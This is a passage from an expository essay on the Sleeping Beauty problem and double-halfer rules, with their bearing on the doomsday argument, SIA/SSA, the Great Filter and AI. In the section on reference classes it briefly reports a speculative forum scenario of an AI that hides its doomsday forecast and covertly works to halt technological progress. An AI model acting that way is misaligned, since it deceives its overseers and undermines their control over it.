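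The model must also cover repeated experiments, in which about a third of Beauty's wakings follow heads. Bostrom considers the case where the researchers run the experiment twice, in consecutive weeks, and Beauty can't tell which run she is in. "Heads" here means that the coin in her present run lands heads. Each of the four possible outcomes of the two tosses has probability 1/4, which she divides equally among the wakings in that outcome.

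| Outcome of the two tosses | Wakings | Credence in each | Contribution to heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| Heads, tails | 3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Tails, heads | 3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Tails, tails | 4 | 1/16 | 0 |

Her credence in heads on waking is therefore 5/12. Conditionalizing on Monday would raise it to 10/17, but Bostrom counts only the agent-parts who know that it is Monday. Every outcome contains two of them, so each gets a credence of 1/8. Four of the eight are in heads runs, so her credence in heads is then 1/2.

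The waking credence moves towards 1/3 as the number of runs increases, and the same calculation gives about 0.39 for three runs and 0.35 for ten. Bostrom considers this an advantage of the model, because the credence matches the frequencies when many wakings actually occur and departs from them only when most of the wakings are merely possible. The drawback is that Beauty's credence about this week's coin depends on whether the experiment includes other weeks, even though the tosses are independent.

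Bostrom also considers bets that exploit his own view. In Beauty and the Bookie, the bookmaker takes the same drug as Beauty and offers her a bet at each waking, before either of them knows the day. She wins $10 if it is Monday and the coin lands heads, and pays $20 if it is Monday and the coin lands tails. If it is Tuesday, no money changes hands. Later on Monday, when both know the day, he offers her $15 on tails against $15 on heads. If she accepts every bet, she gets $10 − $15 on heads and −$20 + $15 on tails, so she loses $5 either way.

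Bostrom answers that she should refuse the first bet, because she would make it twice if the coin landed tails. This is less convincing here than it was against Hitchcock's bets, because the Tuesday bet is void, whereas Hitchcock's second bet cost her money. The answer works under evidential decision theory. Even if it is Tuesday, accepting is a sign that she accepted on Monday and lost $20, so the bet is worth 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5. Under causal decision theory, it is worth 1/2 × $10 − 1/4 × $20 = 0, and a small bonus will lead her to accept a set of bets that loses money.

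### Worlds first, then days

Meacham replaces conditionalization with another rule. He starts from the fact that conditionalization can't handle the passing of time. Someone watching an accurate clock at 9:00 is certain that it is 9:00. A minute later she has to give up that certainty, but conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1.

His rule, compartmentalized conditionalization, uses hypothetical priors, which are the credences a person ought to have if she had no evidence at all. To find her credences now, she

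- sets her prior in every centred world that her present evidence excludes to 0;
- rescales the possible worlds that still have at least one centre, keeping the ratios between their priors, so that they add up to 1;
- divides each world's credence among its remaining centres, in proportion to their priors.

Beauty's priors in the heads world and the tails world are equal because the coin is fair. On waking she can exclude neither world, so her credence in each is 1/2. All of her credence in the heads world goes to H1, while T1 and T2 get 1/4 each if their priors are equal. Learning that it is Monday excludes T2 but not T1, so both worlds are still possible and her credence in each remains 1/2. Her credence in T2 therefore moves entirely to T1, raising it to 1/2, whereas under Lewis's rule two thirds of it goes to H1.

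Meacham argues that his rule keeps beliefs stable over time. Under a rule that works directly with centred worlds, a person's credences in two theories could change arbitrarily between 9:00 and 9:01, because the theories' priors at 9:01 could be in any ratio. Elga and Lewis each need a further principle to link the priors at the two times. On Meacham's rule, a possible world has the same prior at every moment, so credences in worlds change only when evidence excludes some of them.

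R. A. Briggs gave the part of this that concerns whole worlds its usual name, the Halfer Rule: centred evidence changes credences in worlds only by ruling out whole worlds, after which the rest are rescaled. In symbols, if P₀ is a person's prior credence function and E* is the strongest uncentred claim that her evidence entails, then for any uncentred claim X

P(X) = P₀(X | E*).

Builes writes in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* that the rule is equivalent to Meacham's and to one that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern defended in 2006. Builes accepts it too, but Briggs recommends it only to evidential decision theorists. Lewis can't accept it, because "It is Monday" rules out no world.

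### Indexical evidence and certainty about Monday

Pust's *Conditionalization and essentially indexical credence* (2012) gives another reason to doubt the step to 2/3. Pust argues that nobody can conditionalize on beliefs that depend essentially on a word such as "today", whichever of the three main accounts of such beliefs is correct. If so, Beauty can't conditionalize on "Today is Monday". This removes Lewis's reason for 2/3 but doesn't by itself establish 1/2.

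Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that several philosophers have amended conditionalization to account for the passage of time, and that the amended rules agree with the original when someone discovers a centred fact that was already true. "It is Monday" seems to be such a fact, since it was already Monday before the announcement. If Pust's argument rules out even the amended rules, Ackermans would rather give up the three accounts of indexical belief. Schwarz notes that Meacham himself published a replacement for conditionalization in 2010, which Schwarz also defends. Under idealized conditions, following it uniquely maximizes expected accuracy and protects against Dutch books spread over time.

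Hawley keeps ordinary conditionalization, and Beauty's credence in heads is still 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. While Beauty is awake, heads implies that it is Monday, so her credence in heads given Monday is P(heads) / P(Monday). If that ratio and P(heads) are both 1/2, then P(Monday) must be 1. Hawley accepts that Beauty should be certain that it is Monday whenever she wakes during the experiment, and calls this policy optimism. Since she is already certain, being told that it is Monday doesn't change her credences.

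Hawley rejects the indifference between T1 and T2 that Elga and Lewis share, and if Beauty wakes on Tuesday she is certain, falsely, that it is Monday. He compares doubt about the day to a sceptic's doubt about being awake. Vivid dreams can feel like waking life, but he thinks it rational to be certain that he is awake now. The comparison is weak, because Beauty knows of a specific procedure that has an even chance of giving her a Tuesday waking that feels just like Monday's. Accuracy scores don't clearly support him either. Hawley concedes that a linear score favours certainty but the Brier score doesn't. Under the Brier score, Beauty's best credence in Monday is 3/4 (Lewis's figure) if she averages the scores for the two tails-wakings, and 2/3 (Elga's) if she adds them.

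### An argument from time-slices

Builes supports double halfing with a general view called time-slice rationality. On this view, what a person should believe at a moment doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other moments, and she should treat her own past and future opinions as she would treat other people's. If so, no basic rule connects Beauty's credences before and after she learns that it is Monday, so she doesn't have to become more confident of heads.

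Builes then uses this view to choose between averaging inaccuracy and totalling it. Suppose that, after tails, the researchers wake a perfect duplicate of Beauty on Tuesday instead of Beauty herself. If she cares about her own total inaccuracy, she now has only one waking to count, so her best credence in heads is 1/2, rather than 1/3 as in the original experiment. The credence that minimizes her total inaccuracy therefore depends on whether the Tuesday patient is her. If a surgeon replaced half of her body on Monday night and she was evenly unsure whether the Tuesday patient would be her, her best credence would be 5/12. Reading about personal identity could then change her credence about a fair coin.

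Averaging avoids this and gives 1/2 on waking. It also gives 1/2 after the announcement, because Builes averages only over the centres that fit Beauty's present evidence, and each world then has one such centre. Schwarz's averaging gave 2/3 at that point. The results differ because Builes doesn't require Beauty's credences on Monday to conform to her point of view on Sunday.

### Today's coin

Many double halfers disagree with Lewis because they don't think Beauty learns anything that could justify departing from the chance of a fair toss. Michael Titelbaum's *An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers* (2012) challenges this reasoning with a version of the experiment in which the researchers toss a fair coin on Tuesday as well as on Monday, though Tuesday's toss affects nothing. Titelbaum asks how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes not knowing the day, that today's coin will land heads.

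It lands heads in two kinds of case: Monday's coin lands heads, or it is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin lands heads. With the halfer's credences, this comes to

1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

A thirder's credence that today's toss will land heads is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Titelbaum imagines the researchers handing Beauty the coin to toss herself. If she is a double halfer, she is more confident of heads than of tails, even though she knows that the coin is fair and has not been tossed.

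This result applies to anyone who gives heads 1/2 on waking and leaves some credence for Tuesday, including Bostrom, Meacham, Builes and Lewis. Lewis, though, had already accepted that Beauty's evidence can override the chances. The result does not apply to Hawley, whose Beauty is sure that today's coin is Monday's.

Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, accepts the 5/8 but argues that thirders are no better off. Beauty knows that the chance of today's toss landing heads is 1/2, but she also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole. With probability 1/2, there is a single toss on a day when she is awake, and it lands heads. With probability 1/4, there are two such tosses, one heads and one tails, and with probability 1/4 there are two and neither lands heads. If she matches her credences to the chances for the whole experiment, she gets 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8 again. When two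 known chances conflict, the standard rule is to follow the one that applies to the more specific description. But one description here is of a toss within an experiment and the other is of a whole experiment, and neither implies the other in the required way. Pust concludes that the chances don't determine whether her credence should be 1/2 or 5/8.

Ackermans answers that only one of the two inferences has to be faulty, and that thirders can identify it as the second, which begins by giving Monday's coin a credence of 1/2. Thirders dispute that credence because they hold that Beauty learns from being awake that "either the coin landed tails or it is Monday", and that this is inadmissible evidence about Monday's coin. Ackermans supports them with the case of the dreaming Beauty. Double halfers need to trust the chance of Monday's coin and distrust the chance of today's coin, and Ackermans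 finds no argument for that combination. A halfer who rejects the argument from dreams can dispute the diagnosis, but still has to accept the 5/8.

Builes grants that this is a strong objection to double halfers who mainly want to match the chances. He is a double halfer because he thinks rational belief shouldn't depend on personal identity, so an odd verdict about a claim containing the word "today" bothers him less. Only those who share that reason can give this reply.

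### Two coins

Conitzer (2015) goes further in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, using a case about a claim that doesn't involve "today". The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, whatever the results, and erase her memory of Monday's waking. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart. How confident should she be that they landed the same way up?

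On Sunday, Beauty's credence that the coins match is clearly 1/2. If she wakes and sees heads, she can rule out only the world where both coins landed tails. The Halfer Rule gives the other three worlds 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails. She therefore knows on Sunday that she will lower her credence whatever she sees, which violates the Reflection Principle that many halfers cite in their own favour. If someone then tells her the day, only two worlds remain and her credence returns to 1/2. She could foresee that change too, and this time she neither sleeps nor takes a drug between the two credences.

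The objection applies to Meacham, Halpern and Builes. It also applies to Bostrom's model if we divide each world's credence among the agent-parts that have Beauty's present evidence, as he does for repeated experiments. If Beauty were certain that it was Monday, she would keep 1/2, but Hawley's argument for that certainty doesn't carry over to a case where she wakes on both days however the coins land.

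Builes could say that Reflection connects credences at different times and so is not a basic requirement of rationality. But he also wants Beauty to treat her later self as she would treat another person. Someone who knew everything she knows, and also knew the day, would have credence 1/2 in a match whichever day it was. It is hard to see why Beauty should keep her credence at 1/3 when she knows this.

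Meacham had found a similar result. Suppose that after tails Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday, while after heads a second toss decides the colour of Monday's room. When she sees a black room, she rules out half of the heads worlds and none of the tails worlds, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Meacham also describes a case in which scientists make a brain for every experience you might have next. Whatever you experience, it rules out many ordinary worlds but none of the worlds with the brains. He replies that this is a problem only for people with very peculiar beliefs about which worlds are possible. Dorr mentions a difficulty, due to Bostrom, that is harder to set aside. If two theories both imply a universe so large that every possible state of human evidence occurs somewhere in it, no observation rules out either theory, so under the rule evidence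 never favours one over the other.

Conitzer suggests a way out for halfers. Beauty could treat her present waking as a random draw from the wakings in the actual world. If both coins landed heads, she was certain to see heads, and if they differ, she had an even chance of it. Her credence in a match is then

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

This does little to help a double halfer. If she treats the original experiment in the same way, a random waking is certain to fall on Monday after heads and has a 1/2 chance of falling on Monday after tails, so learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3.

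| Method | Heads, on waking | Heads, told that it is Monday | Today's coin lands heads | The two coins match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/3 |
| Random draw | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/8 | 1/2 |

The random draw also makes people with the same information disagree. Suppose the researchers wake Alex on only one of the two days, which they pick at random, and he finds Beauty awake. He was sure to find her awake after tails but had only an even chance after heads, so his credence in heads falls to 1/3. Beauty had an even chance of meeting him at this waking, however the coin landed, so her credence stays at 1/2. Even if they tell each other everything they know, neither will change their credence. The Halfer Rule makes them agree on 1/3, because tails guarantees that Beauty meets Alex at one of her wakings.

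In *When Beauties Disagree* (2015), John Pittard argues against the Halfer Rule and accepts such disagreements. According to Conitzer, Pittard holds that some questions are robustly perspectival, meaning that two people may rightly reach different answers from the same evidence even after unlimited discussion. Conitzer points out that a third person could guarantee a profit by betting with both at their different odds.

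## What each view implies for the doomsday argument, existential risk and AI

The doomsday argument, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, starts from the fact that about 100 billion people have lived so far and concludes that humanity will probably die out much sooner than we would otherwise expect. It has two steps that correspond to Beauty waking up and then learning that it is Monday.

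| Beauty | Humanity |
|---|---|
| She wakes during the experiment | You exist as a human |
| She learns that it is Monday | You learn that you are roughly the 100 billionth human |
| Heads, with one waking | A short future, with few humans in all |
| Tails, with more wakings | A long future, with many humans in all |

Most of the literature on such arguments uses one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class, which is the set of observers, or moments of observers, from which you treat yourself as drawn. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) treats SSA as the halfer position and SIA as the thirder position.

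### The doomsday calculation

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that you start with even odds between the two. The reference class is all humans.

Under SSA, the fact that you exist leaves the odds even. But your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long. Conditionalizing on your rank gives the short future a credence of

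(1/2 × 1/200 billion) / (1/2 × 1/200 billion + 1/2 × 1/200 trillion) = 1000/1001.

Lewis's step from 1/2 to 2/3 is the same calculation, except that tails gives twice as many positions as heads, not a thousand times as many. With the thousandfold ratio, even someone who starts with a credence of 1 percent in the short future ends up at about 91 percent.

Under SIA, the fact that you exist makes the long future a thousand times more likely than the short one. Learning your birth rank then makes it a thousand times less likely, so the two effects cancel and the probability is 1/2. The Halfer Rule also gives 1/2, because both futures contain someone with your birth rank, so you can't rule out either.

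| Rule | Short future, before learning your rank | Short future, after learning your rank |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with all humans in the class | 1/2 | 1000/1001 |
| SIA | 1/1001 | 1/2 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Beauty's situation differs from ours because she existed on Sunday and had a credence in heads before the experiment began, whereas nobody has credences before existing. A thirder can therefore reject SIA. Bostrom notes that Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton treat extra wakings of one person differently from extra people, so they could give Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads without favouring large populations. They would then need another answer to the doomsday argument. A Lewisian halfer instead has to explain why Beauty should conditionalize on its being Monday if we should not conditionalize on our birth rank.

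Accepting the doomsday argument also has odd consequences. Suppose that humanity will toss a fair coin next year. If it lands heads, we will stop having children at 200 billion people. If it lands tails, we will settle other planets and reach 200 trillion. SSA implies that we should now be almost certain the coin will land heads. Lewis's view has the same problem in the Beauty the High Roller case.

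### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA agrees with Lewis about Beauty only if the reference class contains nothing but the wakings in the experiment. Suppose that it also contains one moment on Sunday and one on Wednesday. There are then three moments in the heads world, one of them a waking in the experiment, and four in the tails world, two of them such wakings. When Beauty finds herself in the experiment, her credence in heads becomes

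(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/4) = 2/5.

If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 4/7 instead of 2/3. With k outside moments in the class, her credence is (k + 2)/(3k + 4) before she learns this and (k + 2)/(2k + 3) after. At k = 100 these are about 0.336 and 0.502, so a Beauty who counts the rest of her life is almost a thirder. Armstrong points out that SSA generally gives results closer to SIA's as the class grows, and that the bounds of the class can seem arbitrary.

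The doomsday calculation is just as sensitive to the choice of reference class. If the class also includes 200 trillion aliens who exist in either future, the credence in a short future drops from 1000/1001 to about 2/3. A narrow enough class removes the effect. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe a case in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms after heads, or a thousand after tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the class includes everyone created, your credence in heads should be 100/101. If the class includes only people who know they are in one of the first ten rooms, your credence stays at 1/2.

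The narrowest reference class contains only moments with exactly your present evidence. Under SSA with this class, all worlds that contain at least one such moment keep their prior weights relative to each other, as the Halfer Rule requires. Double halfing is therefore SSA with the narrowest reference class. *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* points out that this class suits Beauty because the drug makes her wakings indistinguishable, but that the doomsday argument uses the class of all humans.

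Future AI systems make it harder to decide who belongs in the reference class. *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, a forum essay, imagines an AI that counts AIs as well as humans, predicts an early end, and hides its forecast while covertly working to stop technological progress. The scenario is speculative and depends on SSA. If the reference class excludes AIs, the doomsday argument doesn't favor extinction over a future in which AIs replace us, since both keep the number of humans low. If the class includes AIs, the fact that we are human is evidence against futures with very many AI minds.

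Bostrom thinks the weakness of the doomsday argument lies in the choice of reference class. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he rejects SIA but calls the argument inconclusive. His reasons depend on the book's full theory, which applies SSA to observer-moments instead of whole observers and lets a person use different reference classes at different moments. The theory allows you to leave people with very different birth ranks out of your class, but doesn't require it.

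If we extend Bostrom's 2007 agent-part model to humanity, learning an early birth rank would leave the probability of a short future at 1/2, just as learning that it is Monday leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion in the 2007 paper, where he mentions the doomsday argument only as the reason people first proposed SIA.

### The cost of escaping doomsday

SIA avoids the doomsday argument by favouring large populations, and Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment illustrates a consequence of this preference. In it, physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. Physical considerations favour neither theory, so the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment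 is unnecessary because SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely.

Cosmologists face a similar choice between a finite and an infinite universe. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive credence to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. Bostrom adds that even two centuries of overwhelming evidence for a finite universe could not change your mind. The same reasoning applies to mathematics. If someone will make a million duplicates of Beauty only if the trillionth digit of pi is even, a thirder who treats duplicates like extra wakings should be almost certain that the digit is even.

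The Halfer Rule avoids this result, but it faces the difficulty about very large universes that Dorr mentioned. Suppose two theories each describe a universe in which every possible observation occurs somewhere. On the first theory, 99 percent of laboratories that measure a certain quantity get a high reading and the rest get a low one by mistake. On the second, only 1 percent get a high reading. Your laboratory gets a high reading. SSA, with all the laboratories in the reference class, raises your credence in the first theory from 1/2 to 99/100. The Halfer Rule leaves it at 1/2, because on either theory someone gets exactly your reading. Repeating the measurement doesn't change this if the universe is large enough to contain every series of readings.

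Meacham's appeal to peculiar beliefs is a weak defence here, because an infinite universe with enough local variation is a serious hypothesis in cosmology. A double halfer could widen the reference class to include people in laboratories with different readings. But once the class includes people with different evidence, the doomsday argument returns, unless the halfer has a principled reason to include people with other readings but exclude people with other birth ranks.

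Matthew Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) argues that every view except SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with even stranger conclusions. The Halfer Rule looks like an exception because it keeps the probability of a short future at 1/2, but it does so by giving up ordinary conditionalization on centred evidence. Anyone unwilling to give that up has reason to side with Adelstein.

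### Whether evolution shows that AI is easy to build

Shulman and Bostrom applied SSA and SIA to an argument about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers could probably do so before long. The objection is that, however unlikely intelligence was to evolve, we would find ourselves on a planet where it had. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the hypothesis that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them.

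With a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives no reason to prefer either the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily or the hypothesis that it is hard to evolve, provided that the universe is large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere on both. This is because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA makes the easy hypothesis 10^1000 times more likely. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone using SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

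Under SSA, details of the evolutionary record can still be informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved sophisticated memory and tool use outside the human line. Observers like us had to have intelligent ancestors but did not have to find intelligence in other lineages, so these cases suggest that evolving such abilities is not extremely hard once nervous systems exist.

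The timing of evolution on Earth also bears on how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. A hard step is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen in time, the gaps between them, and between the last one and the end of habitability, tend to be similar in length. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left. If there were seven hard steps, only 21 percent of planets like Earth that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Under the same model, it is very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and that SSA perhaps gives it moderate support.

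The SSA part of this argument depends on the kind of broad reference class that Lewisian halfers need. It does not work under the Halfer Rule in a very large universe, because some civilization there finds clever octopuses whether they are common or rare. Finding them on our own planet therefore does not change a double halfer's credences.

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, copying it would take enormous computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16. Shortcuts might reduce the requirement by an unknown amount. Engineers have since made most of their progress by training neural networks, without rerunning evolution. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person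 a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody now needs the evolutionary argument to show that engineers can build highly capable systems, although their success doesn't show how much luck evolution needed.

### A filter still ahead of us

SIA removes the doomsday argument in its usual form, but Katja Grace argued that it supports another one. The economist Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever stops almost all dead matter from giving rise to a civilization that spreads through space. The sky looks empty, so at least one step on the way must be very unlikely. If that step is behind us, our prospects may be good, but if it is still ahead, we will probably fail to get past it. In *SIA doomsday* (2010), Grace argued that SIA makes it more likely that the filter is ahead.

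Hanson's *Very Bad News* explains the argument with three possible worlds, each containing three planets. In the first world, the filter stops two planets before life begins. In the second, it stops two before intelligence evolves, and in the third, it stops two before they colonize space. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. SIA therefore gives the third world a credence of 3/5.

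The other rules give different numbers. The table below assumes one observer per planet at each stage and equal prior credence in the three worlds. For SSA, the reference class contains observers at our stage and later.

| The filter comes before | Planets at our stage | Planets that colonize space | SIA | SSA | Halfer Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 2/7 | 1/3 |
| Intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 2/7 | 1/3 |
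| Space colonization | 3 | 1 | 3/5 | 3/7 | 1/3 |

SSA also favours the late filter here, because a larger share of the observers in that world are at our stage. But the result depends on the reference class. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace explains that SSA affects only filters between stages that the class at least partly includes. A class that extends back to earlier creatures also makes smaller past filters more likely.

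The Halfer Rule looks neutral in the table only because the table assumes that each world is certain to contain someone with your evidence. Grace's third principle, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, weights each world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences. For claims about what the world is like, this is the Halfer Rule applied to everything you perceive and remember. If each planet at our stage has only a tiny chance of producing someone with your exact experiences, three planets have almost three times the chance of one, and the credence in a late filter is again close to 3/5. Halfers move towards 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty for the same reason when Dorr's skylight is added. The double halfer's credence in a late filter stays at 1/3 only if the universe is so large that someone is bound to have your experiences.

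Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), concludes that all three principles make extinction more likely than people had thought, though SSA gives different results for some parameters. Hanson accepted the argument and drastically raised his estimate of existential risk. A powerful AI might overcome the obstacles to interstellar travel, so AI is a poor explanation for why we see no other civilizations. As Shulman and Bostrom report, Grace therefore argued that SIA and the Great Filter should lower our credence that AI capable of such travel is possible.

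Two objections weaken the case for a late filter. *SIA won't doom you* points out that Grace's model ignores time, although we know roughly how old our galaxy is and arguments about the filter depend on when civilizations appear. The second objection is that an advanced civilization could run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, so SIA strongly favours worlds where such civilizations exist. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that this reverses Grace's conclusion, and Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point. Anyone who uses SIA to predict a late filter has to explain why the much larger boost it gives to simulations doesn't outweigh its support for that prediction.

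The choice between the rules also affects estimates of how many other civilizations there are. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, SIA leads to high credence that expanding alien civilizations will become visible from Earth, typically after about 1.5 billion years. SSA, with observers in intelligent civilizations as the reference class, leads to higher credence that humanity is alone.

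### Linked decisions instead of credences

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids choosing between SSA and SIA. An agent keeps the ordinary probability of each world, which is 1/2 for Beauty's coin, and never adjusts it for her own existence or position. She then considers how her decision is linked to others' decisions. A linking, such as "we all choose alike", restricts which combinations of choices are possible. It is self-confirming if it comes true when everyone involved believes it. The agent accepts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same, and picks the choice with the highest expected value.

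Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay x pounds for a coupon worth £1 if the coin lands tails. If she adds up the gains of all her wakings, the coupon's expected value is

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she pays up to 2/3, as a thirder would. If she averages the gains over her wakings, it is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, and she pays up to 1/2, as a halfer would. If she averages over two outsiders as well, her limit is 3/5, which corresponds to a credence of 2/5 in heads. This matches the result of adding Sunday and Wednesday to the reference class. Armstrong concludes that changing the class under SSA is closely analogous to changing whose welfare an average utilitarian cares about.

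The distinction also explains why bets seem to favour thirders. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that when payoffs add up, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximizes her expected total payout, while a halfer sometimes does not. Someone who cares about the average has no reason to accept expected total payout as the test.

Armstrong treats the Presumptuous Philosopher in the same way. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds because he places no value on gains to his many counterparts in the larger universe. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total welfare accepts enormous odds in favour of the larger universe, because if that universe is real, all his counterparts win along with him.

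In discussing the doomsday argument, Armstrong compares two coupons that each pay £1. The first pays if humanity survives to reach the larger population, which has probability p. The second pays on an unrelated event with the same probability. An average utilitarian values the second more because it can pay when the population is smaller, and a pound then raises the average more. With p = 1/2 and populations of 200 billion and 200 trillion, the second coupon is worth 500.5 times as much to her as the first. A total utilitarian values the two equally. The average utilitarian believes survival is exactly as likely as the unrelated event, even though her preference looks like a fear of extinction.
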